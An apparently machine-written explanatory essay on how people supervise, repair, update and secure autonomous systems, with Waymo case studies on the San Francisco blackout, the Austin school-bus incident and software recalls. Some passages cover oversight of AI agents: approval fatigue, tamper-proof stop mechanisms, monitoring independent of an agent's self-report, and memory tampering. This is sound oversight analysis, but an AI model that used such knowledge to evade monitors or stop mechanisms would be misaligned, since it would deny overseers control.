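# How people maintain, update and secure autonomous AI systems

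## What autonomous systems still need from people

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out its actions for a period without a person directing each one. Examples include driverless taxis, robots that fetch goods in a warehouse, and software agents that book travel or write code for a user. All of them depend on people to watch them while they run, help them when they get stuck, repair them, update their software and defend them against attackers. Some of these people work for the developer, the organisation that builds the system and can change its model or code. Others work for the operator, the organisation or person that runs the system, though sometimes one company is both developer and operator.

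### Independence in the task, not in the upkeep

Autonomy here means carrying out a task independently within set limits. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) uses the word for AI systems that perform tasks without human intervention "in specific operating contexts". It contrasts this with older automation, which follows fixed rules to a predictable result.

Driving has the most carefully worked-out definitions, because engineers, lawmakers and carmakers all needed to agree on who the driver is. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the vehicle engineers' association SAE International, sets out six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At Level 4, the system does all of the driving, which includes steering, braking, accelerating, watching and responding to the road, and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing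 the destination. If something fails or conditions move outside its limits, the system must also reach a "minimal risk condition" without human help. This is a stable stop that makes a crash less likely. SAE International gives the example of a driverless vehicle that fails in a city centre, switches on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help. At Level 3, the system may instead prompt a person to take over, and need only keep driving for at least several seconds while that person responds.

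Engineers call these limits the operating domain, meaning the places and conditions in which a system may run on its own. They can include road types, speeds, weather, daylight and a boundary on a map. In its chart of the levels of driving automation, SAE International (2021) describes Level 4 features as driving "under limited conditions" and only when all the required conditions hold. The domain can be very narrow. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, so knowing a system's level is of little use without also knowing its domain.

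A system's autonomy does not depend on how much upkeep it needs. A vehicle stays at Level 4 even if a technician cleans its sensors every night and engineers rewrite its software every month, while a hand-operated water pump has no autonomy even if it goes years without a repair. SAE International lists repair and maintenance under "fleet operations", the work of whoever manages the vehicles, along with dispatching them, arranging remote help and dealing with the police. It also avoids the word "autonomous", partly because the word obscures whether a vehicle relies on outside parties for important functions. That is a fair complaint, but the word is still useful if it refers only to the task.

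### The four jobs

**Supervising** means watching a running system with the power to correct or stop it. In a driverless fleet, much of the human contact is narrower remote assistance, in which a person advises a vehicle from a distance while it still does the driving. In teleoperation, a person at a distance directly controls a machine's movement. The difference can change a vehicle's classification, according to the chair of the committee responsible for the levels of driving automation, interviewed in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), a magazine published by SAE International. A driverless vehicle that signals its operations centre for help with a passing manoeuvre counts as Level 3 if a person there drives it past with a joystick, but as Level 4 if the person sends instructions and the vehicle carries them out. A Level 4 fleet can therefore use remote assistance quite often without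 losing its classification.

Supervision overlaps with monitoring, which means collecting and checking measurements of how a deployed system behaves. But an analyst can monitor a system's behavior a week later, with no power over any particular action.

**Repairing** covers both broken parts and faulty behaviour. A technician at the operator's depot can replace a camera or a worn wheel. The developer usually has to fix faulty software, since few operators have the code or the right to alter it. In the meantime, the operator or the developer may be able to roll the system back to an earlier version.

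Developers may **update** a system even when nothing has broken, for example to add a new map or a new type of product. They often send the change over the air, meaning through a network connection. If the system uses machine learning, an update may also involve retraining, in which engineers run the training procedure again on newer data. This changes the model's numerical weights and ideally leaves the code unchanged. *Acquiring Maintainable AI-Enabled Systems* (Cruickshank and Kohtz, 2023) reports that some models need retraining daily and others only monthly or yearly.

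Cruickshank and Kohtz, both United States Army officers, argue that designing the tests and the retraining procedure takes an experienced data scientist, but that a soldier without advanced education can learn to run the procedure from a written guide. They therefore want contractors to supply the expertise and service members to do the frequent jobs. A military unit might move between town and countryside several times in one operation, and sending the model back to a contractor each time would be slow and expensive. They base their argument on industry practice, not on a trial of this arrangement. Still, it shows that operators choose whether the developer will maintain a system when they buy it, and that the contract has to give them enough rights over data and documents to choose otherwise.

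**Securing** a system means finding and fixing vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses an attacker can use to make the system do things its owner has not allowed. It also includes controlling access and watching for intruders. Security teams at the developer and the operator share this work, often with the cloud company whose computers run the system if it is a software agent. In a report on managing the risks of AI agents, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) propose that developers protect an agent's memory against tampering and create checkpoints to which the agent can return. Operators would set the rules on what the agent may remember and who may have access, and cloud companies would keep sessions separate and clear each one when it ends. They do not specify who should run the continuous monitoring, only that it should work independently of the agent and not rely on the agent's own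 account of itself. An obvious weakness of dividing the work this way is that each party can assume another is watching.

Together these jobs can cost more than building the system. Cruickshank and Kohtz cite two official estimates, 72 percent and 67 percent, for the share of an American military programme's cost that comes from operation and support after delivery. The figures describe military equipment in general, not AI specifically, but they explain why the two officers want planning for upkeep to start before anyone signs a contract.

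### Why the work does not end

Four things prevent a developer from finishing an autonomous system before selling it. An imaginary warehouse robot can illustrate them.

A machine-learning model depends on patterns in its training data and can become less accurate when conditions change after training, a problem known as drift. Cruickshank and Kohtz describe a vehicle-recognition model that fails merely because the background has changed from urban to rural. Similarly, a warehouse robot whose vision software was trained on brown cardboard boxes may start to drop parcels when a supplier switches to glossy black plastic. No part of the robot has broken, but somebody has to notice the problem and retrain the model.

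Software also contains undiscovered faults. Testers try the situations they can think of, but for complex systems the list is never complete. SAE International concedes that no set of tests could conclusively verify even a driving feature's level of automation. Two warehouse robots might reach a crossing at the same instant, which never happened in testing, and each wait indefinitely for the other. The fault was in the code from the start, and a programmer has to write a patch, a software change that removes it.

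Unlike ordinary faults, attackers look for whatever the last repair left open, and that search is getting faster. Bengio and colleagues report that new AI models have raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1000 percent, which helps defenders only if they fix them before somebody else exploits them. Even a robot that has run unchanged for years becomes insecure when a researcher publishes a way to break into its wireless chip, and its operator then needs a patch.

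The last reason would remain even if engineers eliminated the other three. People decide what behaviour is acceptable, and they revise that decision as they gain experience or acquire new legal duties. A warehouse manager may allow robots to pass within half a metre of staff and then, after complaints, insist on a full metre. The robots met the old standard, so no measurement of faults would have revealed a problem, and a person had to set the new standard.

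### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), by a psychologist at University College London, is the best-known account of how automation affects the workers who remain. It deals mainly with industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge began with a 1975 observation by Bibby and colleagues that even highly automated systems, such as electric power networks, need people to supervise, adjust, maintain, expand and improve them. Most of the paper is about the supervisors in the control room and why automation can make their job harder.

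She argues that a designer who thinks of the worker as slow and unreliable will automate as much as possible, leaving the worker whatever the designer could not work out how to automate. Nobody selected these tasks because people are good at them. There are usually two: checking that the automatic controls are working, and taking over, or calling somebody who can, when they are not.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced worker can change a plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge points out that after months of watching the automatic controls, an experienced worker may have become an inexperienced one. Knowledge also declines, because people recall most easily what they use often, and because they learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.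 She mentions a worry that the plants of her time depended on skills their staff had acquired under manual control, which later staff would never have the chance to acquire.

By the time a worker takes over, something has already gone wrong, so the worker needs more than ordinary skill. The worker also needs to know what the plant has been doing, which takes time to absorb. Workers on manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but a worker who has to act at once has no time to do this.

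People are also needed to watch the system, but according to vigilance experiments that Bainbridge cites, even a highly motivated person cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An alarm can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes make workers write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The worker also cannot check the computer's decisions one by one, because the designer installed it to decide faster and better than a person, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge asks on what basis the worker can judge them if human judgement was inadequate for making them in the first place, and she calls this "an impossible task".

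She concludes that the most successful systems, in which people rarely have to step in, may need the greatest investment in training, because the work itself provides so little practice. This runs against the usual expectation that better automation needs less training.

She proposed remedies, though she did not think they would solve everything. Workers can control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on a simulator, but nobody can program a simulator with an unforeseen fault. The plant should shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, only an automatic response is fast enough. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

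### What later work supports

A person who takes over an automated system after only watching it performs worse than someone who was controlling it all along, because their skills have faded, their attention has slackened or they no longer have a clear picture of the situation. Researchers now call this the out-of-the-loop problem. Strauch's 2017 review, *Ironies of Automation*, borrows Bainbridge's title and traces how her paper contributed to research on this problem, on complacency and on the loss of skill. Strauch, who had retired from the US transport accident investigation agency, judged the problems still unresolved.

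Some steps of the argument have better support than others. Strauch describes an experiment by Wickens and Kessel, from about the same period as Bainbridge's paper, in which people detected failures better when they were controlling a system by hand than when they were monitoring an automated one. This is direct evidence that a person's role, and not only their ability, affects how well they detect failures. The half-hour limit comes from tasks in which almost nothing happens, so it applies to a guard in front of a quiet screen but much less clearly to a remote worker who answers a request every few minutes. On loss of skill, Strauch cites an aviation accident in which a lack of manual practice played a part. One accident is evidence that the mechanism Bainbridge described occurs, but not of how often it occurs or how quickly skills fade.

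Bainbridge's argument about control rooms applies most strongly to Level 3 cars, where a person must be ready to take over within seconds. A Level 4 vehicle stops by itself, which is close to what Bainbridge recommended for plants that can shut down cheaply. But a car stopped in a lane of traffic may badly delay everyone behind it, and the remote worker who then helps has not been following the situation. The problem seems somewhat smaller in repair, because technicians who look after a large fleet see the common faults every day and stay in practice. A rare fault, however, may be as unfamiliar to them as it was to Bainbridge's control-room worker.

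### Approving, interrupting and maintaining

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes two human safeguards that discussions of AI control often treat as the same. A person who must approve an action before the system takes it is usually called a "human in the loop". If that person does nothing, the system doesn't act. A "human on the loop" can only interrupt the system, so the action goes ahead unless they step in. Baum and Laux compare the first person to a gate and the second to a switch.

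A system that acts if a person approves can look almost identical on a screen to one that acts unless a person vetoes it within a limited time. An older scale of automation places the second just one step above the first, but Baum and Laux argue that they differ in kind. One vehicle can also combine several arrangements. It might require confirmation before it changes lanes, choose its own route unless somebody objects, and brake in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene.

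People who must approve a long series of actions stop reading them. Bengio and colleagues note that two AI companies, Anthropic and Perplexity, identify this approval fatigue as a central weakness, and that Microsoft wants only higher-impact or uncertain actions to go to a human reviewer. People who can interrupt an agent instead avoid the stream of requests, but they must notice problems in time, which raises the difficulties with monitoring that Bainbridge described. Interrupting also requires a stop mechanism that the agent cannot tamper with, and it does not undo what the agent has already done. Bengio and colleagues cite measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often but also interrupted more often. These users seem to have shifted from approving toward interrupting, but the measurements do not show whether they caught a larger share of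 the errors.

The roles of approving and interrupting a system's actions do not include maintenance. Both deal with an action that the system is about to take or is already taking, while maintenance happens between runs and changes what the system will do in all later runs. If a warehouse worker rejects a robot's wrong choice of parcel, the robot will keep making the same choice until somebody corrects the model. Supervisors in either role would also have no reason to act on a vulnerability that no attacker has used yet, because the robot would still be behaving normally.

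Baum and Laux also count as a human on the loop someone who works with a delay, reading the logs every day or week and then adjusting the system or ordering retraining. By this broader definition, some updating is a form of oversight, though they agree that such a person cannot change decisions already made. Replacing a worn sensor hardly fits the definition. They also describe how the work is spread over time. The operator repeatedly sets up, uses and inspects the system, all within the much longer period in which the developer is responsible for design and updates, from first release until the system goes out of service.

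Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI agent with information stored from earlier sessions may stop behaving as it did when it was approved for use, even if nobody has updated it. Its maintainers then have to maintain its memory as well as its code, and may need to restore an earlier copy of that memory.

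## Robotaxis that ask for help: the San Francisco blackout and the Austin school bus

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the leading driverless taxi service in the United States. It both develops and operates its cars, so the people who answer the cars' requests for help, clean them and rewrite their software mostly work for Waymo or its contractors. Two incidents within a month showed how much the cars depend on the people who answer their requests. In San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars sent requests at once that the workers could not reply in time. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a worker's reply led a car to pass a school bus that was picking up children.

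### How a car asks for help

Much of the public detail about remote assistance comes from an inquiry by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. On 3 February 2026 he sent 14 questions to seven companies: Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. His office later published the replies. Aurora, which develops driverless trucks, compares a remote assistant's job to that of a dispatcher who advises a human truck driver (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*). Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations and a former naval aviator, rejects Markey's comparison with aircraft dispatch. He writes that an aircraft dispatcher follows a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's workers do not continuously watch any car.

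When a Waymo car's software meets something ambiguous, it sends a request for help, and a dispatching system matches this with a free worker trained for that type of question. According to Tangermann's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, which draws on a 2024 Waymo post, the worker can see live pictures from the car's exterior cameras and may choose a lane or propose a path around an obstacle. Many tasks are simpler, such as checking whether anyone is still in the car or whether the cabin is clean. A Waymo spokesperson quoted in Blaze Media's *In Senate hot seat, Waymo denies overseas 'response agents' secretly operate its* (2026) described the requests as, "generally speaking, multiple-choice questions posed to them by the vehicle". The worker then returns to the pool, and their next request may come from a different car.

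The car's own software controls it throughout, whether it is driving or stopped, and can reject or delay the advice. McNamara's letter describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it, and moved only when the road was clear. He says the cars resolve the "vast majority" of requests on their own before a worker answers.

A smaller group, the Event Response Team, works only in the United States and handles collisions, police, distressed passengers and towing. According to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), a remote worker in Michigan called 911 after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, in early 2026. The worker later directed the car to the kerb, where it waited for the police.

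### Low-speed remote driving at Tesla

McNamara states that Waymo has never used remote driving. Tesla permits it as a last resort. According to Tesla's letter, the worker first gives advice or sends a simple command, for example to reboot a system, change a waypoint or nudge the car a short distance forward or back. If nothing else works, the worker may take direct control, but only while the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and the software then caps its speed at 10 mph. Tesla allows this so that a worker can move a badly placed car without waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it.

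Delay matters much more in remote driving than in giving advice, because the worker steers using a slightly outdated picture. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the inquiry report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 4.7 metres at 35 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph. Tesla's speed cap therefore removes much of the danger, though the car could still hit a pedestrian close by.

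Waymo has also built a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained worker can prompt it to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of traffic. As of February 2026 nobody had used the tool outside training. Waymo's worker has far less freedom than Tesla's, but both decide remotely that a stopped car should move and roughly where it should go.

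### What the companies disclosed

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), published on the same day as McNamara's letter, reports that about 70 workers are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per worker. About half of the workers are in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest are in the Philippines. The median one-way delay between car and worker is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

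Markey's office objects that the delay on the Philippine connection is two-thirds longer, and takes this as evidence against Waymo's claim that physical distance matters less than the network. But these figures cover only transmission. A complete exchange takes several seconds because a person has to look at the scene and choose an answer, so an extra tenth of a second each way adds little. A stronger objection is that a median doesn't show the longest delays. May Mobility, whose usual delay is between 100 and 140 milliseconds, told the senator's staff that its worst case was 500 milliseconds, while McNamara's letter gives no worst case.

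Waymo trains the workers in the Philippines in the road rules of the places they serve, but they need only a local driving licence, not an American one. Markey's office calls this an unprecedented safety risk, since a foreign licence does not show that the holder knows American traffic law. The office offers no evidence that these workers make more mistakes, and Waymo has published no error rates that could show whether they do.

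All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles need help. Waymo treated the figure as a trade secret and argued in its letter that the raw number reveals little because the cars resolve most requests themselves. May Mobility answered that its rate keeps changing and that no standard exists for comparing companies. Motional said that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6 percent by 2026. This shows that its vehicles got better at getting past such obstacles relative to other problems, but not how often they still ask for help.

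Futurism's *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* repeats a comment from Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, who suspects that the companies keep quiet because the number "would make it clear how not-capable these systems really are". She is guessing at their motive, and fear of competitors would explain the silence just as well. Without the number, nobody outside Waymo can work out whether 70 people are enough. Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, to investigate remote assistance, and Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that he is also working on legislation.

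### The blackout of 20 December 2025

On a Saturday, a fire at a PG&E substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there, according to Fortune. Traffic signals went dark along major streets.

Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each driver stops and then takes a turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car would sometimes also send a confirmation request before crossing. The company had introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, and it had worked well enough in smaller outages. On 20 December the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests came in a burst. The workers answering them fell behind, and some cars waited for replies in streets that were already jammed.

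Some of the cars stopped short of intersections with their hazard lights flashing, and others stopped in the middle of them. A man in the Mission District saw five at the intersection outside his apartment, and the driver taking him to the airport had to swerve between them. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. The service resumed on Sunday afternoon.

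The fullest public count came from a hearing that San Francisco's supervisors held on 2 March 2026, summarised by SFCTA, the county transportation authority. Over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases somebody had to retrieve a car manually, and police, fire or other emergency crews handled at least two of these. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout.

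The figure of 1,500 may count stalls rather than individual cars, with some cars stalling more than once. Fortune described Waymo's fleet in the city as "hundreds" of cars, and two months later the company had about 3,000 vehicles across six cities. This uncertainty does not affect the number of manual retrievals or the harm to emergency services.

At the hearing Waymo apologised and confirmed that the surge had slowed its replies to the cars and to emergency crews calling its hotline. City officials complained that one response had taken almost an hour. By then the company had begun to send its cars information about regional power cuts, so they could cross dark signals more decisively. It had also given hotline staff more training and set up a system to sort urgent problems from minor ones. But its representatives declined to say how long the stalled cars had blocked traffic, what the ratio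 of remote workers to cars was, or when the company would have more capacity.

Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune that the incident looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars began to have trouble. Before Waymo had given its own explanation, Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar of automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars might have lost their wireless connection or rejected everything the workers suggested. He also suspected that the industry had poor systems for queuing and sorting requests when there were too many. Waymo's account three days later supports this last suspicion, although it does not rule out that some cars also had other problems.

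### Why requests that arrive together overwhelm the staff

A simple calculation shows how such a backlog can form. The rates in it are assumed, because Waymo keeps the real ones secret. The average number of workers busy at any moment is:

load = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × handling time in hours

Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and a worker spends 30 seconds, or 1/120 of an hour, on each request. On average, 3,000 × 1 × 1/120 = 25 workers are busy. Now suppose the power fails and only 1,500 cars ask for help, but each asks every two minutes, or 30 times an hour. The load rises to 1,500 × 30 × 1/120 = 375 workers, fifteen times as many.

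On an ordinary day, robotaxis ask for help for unrelated reasons. A delivery van might block a lane in Phoenix while a passenger leaves a door open in Los Angeles. If requests arrive independently like this, the number of busy workers varies around the average of 25 with a standard deviation of about 5, the square root of 25. A company with 40 people on duty could then reply promptly almost all the time, and 70 would seem more than enough.

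A blackout removes the independence this estimate relies on. Hundreds of cars send the same question within minutes because of a single cause, so the cars that are normally quiet no longer offset the busy ones. Months of records from ordinary days would give the company an accurate average but almost no warning of such a surge.

With 70 workers in the assumed blackout, the company could answer 8,400 requests an hour while the cars tried to send 45,000. If every car had to wait for its answer before moving on, it would get one about every 11 minutes instead of every two. About 1,200 of the 1,500 cars would be stopped and waiting for an answer at any moment. Even this assumes that every worker on duty worldwide could stop other work to help San Francisco.

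The real rate was probably much lower. Waymo's cars crossed a little over 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, and only some crossings led to a request. At 30 seconds each, 70 workers could answer 7,000 requests in 50 minutes. The backlog therefore probably had another cause as well. Perhaps each request took longer than usual, only some workers were certified to answer that question, or stalled cars created further requests. Smith observed that robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis, so a worker might have to free one car before the next could move. A late answer can then cause a new jam and more requests.

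Keeping 375 people on duty for a rare emergency would be expensive, and most of them would have nothing to do on a normal day. They would also lose their skill for lack of practice, as Bainbridge warned of control-room workers. It is cheaper to reduce the other numbers in the formula. If better information about the outage led each car to ask for help only once every 20 minutes, the same 1,500 cars would need about 38 workers. This is roughly what Waymo's update is meant to achieve, though it gives up a human check that the company once thought prudent. Suspending the service early, as Koopman advises, would reduce the number of vehicles. Zoox's letter describes a milder version of this, in which the company tracks how busy its remote workers are and makes fewer robotaxis available when they have too much to do. That limits new trips, but a car already at a dark signal still has to finish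 its drive.

Better software may make a surge in requests for help harder to handle. McNamara writes that Waymo's cars now ask for help less often per mile than they used to, and that staffing will change accordingly. If the company staffs for average demand, fewer people will be on duty when the next citywide problem arrives. Roy (2025), in *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, reported that experts wanted regulators to set rules for remote operations. A sensible first rule would be to require a test under a sudden heavy load.

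### Recovery, cleaning and repair

Remote staff can't get a car with a flat battery moving again by giving it advice. On 4 July 2026, after the fireworks near the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a large park in the north of San Francisco, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* puts the number at about a dozen, but both outlets report that some cars ran out of power. Waymo's roadside crew cleared some of them, and tow trucks took others.

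At one corner, a line of robotaxis sat behind a disabled Waymo car instead of driving around it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers further back slowly realised that the robotaxis were not going to move, and overtook them one by one. One breakdown had stopped several working vehicles, much as Smith had seen in December.

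Most physical upkeep is more routine and happens at depots. McNamara lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, security guards and "service specialists" who get the cars ready for passengers, and he describes the remote workers as a small part of the staff behind the fleet. With no driver to notice and clean up a mess on the back seat, a driverless car needs someone at a depot to do it. *Cleaning Up Poop* (Reist, 2026) introduces an interview with an anonymous contractor at Waymo's San Francisco depots, who had found human faeces and worse in the cars. This account of the cleaning is easy to believe, but the *Bay Area Current*, which published the interview, is openly hostile to Waymo, so its broader claims about the company deserve caution.

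Somebody has to keep the sensors clean, because dirt on a camera or laser scanner can hide part of the road. Technicians also have to calibrate the sensors, which means measuring exactly where each one points and correcting the software's record of it. If that record is wrong by one degree, the software will place a cyclist 50 metres away almost 90 centimetres to one side of their true position. A knock in a car park or a replaced part could cause such an error without visible damage. Markey did not ask about this work, and the companies volunteered little about it, but Interiano mentions that Aurora has helped a Dallas training group set up an apprenticeship in sensor calibration, diagnostics and vehicle repair.

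Companies and cities have also argued about who should recover a stranded car. Motional may send its own field staff when remote help fails. In San Francisco, city officials and Waymo told the March hearing that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move its cars, and Smith writes that these crews are in effect subsidising the industry. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new standards after the July gridlock, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle*. He wants operators to prove in exercises before deployment that they can handle major events and quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes, according to EVwire. Later that month Kevin Mullin, a Bay Area Democrat in Congress, introduced the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act. Its supporters say it would set national standards to keep driverless vehicles out of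 the way of emergency crews, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026).

### The school bus in Austin

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the Austin incident in a preliminary account based on video, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction, and extended its two stop arms while its red lights flashed. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a bus in this situation.

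An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three passenger vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another vehicle passed the bus on the Waymo car's side of the road. A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. None of the six vehicles that passed the bus hit anyone.

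The car's first action had been correct, and it would have stayed correct if nobody had answered before the bus pulled away. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally. In CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, defended the company with a similar comparison, saying that its cars safely meet thousands of school buses a week and do better around them than human drivers. That comparison is little help here, because the car had already done better than the other drivers before a worker's answer led it to pass the bus too.

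Markey's office asks whether the worker lacked an American licence or saw an outdated picture because of a slow connection. The NTSB's account makes both unlikely. The worker was in Michigan, so neither the overseas delay nor the policy on Philippine licences applied. The bus was standing still, so a picture from a second earlier would probably have shown much the same scene. The wording of the prompt may have contributed, since it combines two questions. A worker who saw the school bus but missed its lights would answer "No", as would one who saw flashing lights but did not recognise the vehicle as a school bus. The car could not distinguish these mistakes from the answer alone. Time pressure may also have contributed, because Waymo measures its workers' performance by handling time as well as correctness. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it released this account and expected the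 full investigation to take 12 to 14 months.

*NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* (Chen, 2026) reports that Waymo had already recalled its software the month before to correct how its cars behave around school buses, and that NHTSA was still questioning in November 2026 whether the fix worked.

### Can a car recognise bad advice?

Every company assured Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox made the broadest promise, saying its robotaxi would not act on any guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Markey's office argues that the Austin incident casts doubt on these assurances.

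It does, but more for some kinds of advice than for others. If a worker proposes a path and a cyclist rides into it, the mistake is fairly harmless because the car can detect the cyclist with its own sensors and wait. In Austin, the car asked the worker about a fact its software was uncertain of, so it had little to check the answer against. A safeguard against collisions would not have caught the error, because nothing stood in the car's path. Driving on was dangerous only because children might cross, and illegal only because the signals were active.

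Waymo's wording is narrower than Zoox's. McNamara writes that the car "can" reject suggestions and that Waymo designed it to refuse unsafe path suggestions. The Austin incident is consistent with both statements, but it shows how little they guarantee when the worker answers a question about what the car is looking at. Waymo could require a second worker to agree before a car abandons a stop for a possible school bus, or have the car stay put while it detects an extended stop arm. Either rule would take more time and add to the workload, and in a blackout the company needs to reduce both.

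One incident cannot show how often workers make such mistakes. Markey asked for every crash or near-miss that remote assistance had contributed to. Motional said it had none, while Waymo treated its detailed incident records as confidential.

The companies have a serious case that advising a car is different from driving it. McNamara argues that onboard software does all the steering and braking and avoids collisions in real time, so a delayed message does not leave the car without a driver. If the connection fails, the car can look for a place to pull over. Aurora adds that its trucks accept no remote commands for steering, braking or acceleration, so an intruder cannot drive one by sending such commands. Waymo paid the certification company TÜV SÜD to audit its remote assistance in 2025. TÜV SÜD confirmed that it followed the industry's best practice, including the distinction between assistance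 and remote driving.

This is persuasive about who operates the controls, but the worker in Michigan caused the car to pass the bus without touching them. In the blackout, cars stayed stuck in the road because they didn't get advice, which the companies describe as optional. When Markey asked him at a Senate hearing in February 2026, Peña agreed that people help the cars through difficult driving situations.

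Smith thinks the cars' behaviour while they wait should also affect their classification. If a car keeps moving safely or comes to a stable stop (a minimal risk condition), he considers Level 4 the right label. If it pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not, he says Level 3 is arguably more accurate. For four years he has urged SAE International to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, and he cites the cars that stopped in San Francisco's intersections as the reason it needs one.

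## Waymo's software recalls: fixes that did not hold

In January 2026, a remote worker's wrong answer sent one Waymo car past a school bus in Austin. A fault in the driving software can affect far more journeys, because every car running the same release has it. Waymo filed at least five software recalls between December 2025 and November 2026. Two of them concerned school buses and closed freeway lanes, and in both cases similar incidents kept happening after Waymo had updated the whole fleet.

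A software recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a vehicle's software has a safety defect and that the company will correct it. The new software reaches the cars over the air, so they don't have to go back to a garage. Waymo owns its robotaxis, so it has no private owners to notify, and it has sometimes finished the repair weeks before filing the notice. The defect may therefore already be fixed when news of a Waymo recall appears.

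### From an incident to a recall

Waymo learns of incidents from its own fleet monitoring and from outsiders such as police officers, school districts and journalists. Its Field Safety Committee reviews them and can restrict where the cars drive or order a hotfix, a software change released ahead of the normal schedule. Engineers look for the cause, write the change and test it. Waymo then sends the new software to the fleet in stages, so that any new mistake reaches only some of the cars at first. Waymo also needs to protect these updates from attackers, who could otherwise send the cars their own software.

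A separate body, the Safety Board, decides whether to conduct a recall. Waymo then reports the defect, the number of vehicles, the chronology and the remedy to NHTSA. The agency acknowledges the report and asks for anything missing, but does not test the remedy first. If incidents continue, it can open a recall query, an investigation into whether the remedy was adequate.

### The school-bus fault

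In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traces the school-bus fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature that kept them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the way while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

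Each part was reasonable by itself, and the fault appeared only when the two worked together, a combination that testers could easily miss.

On 22 September a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus, then passed it before the stop arm had retracted. Police issued no citation, but Waymo's monitoring caught the incident, which the company later identified as the first known case. On the same day in Atlanta, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and then drove around the front of it, near children who were getting off. Press coverage of the Atlanta incident led NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency had only the Atlanta case on file but thought earlier ones very likely because Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week.

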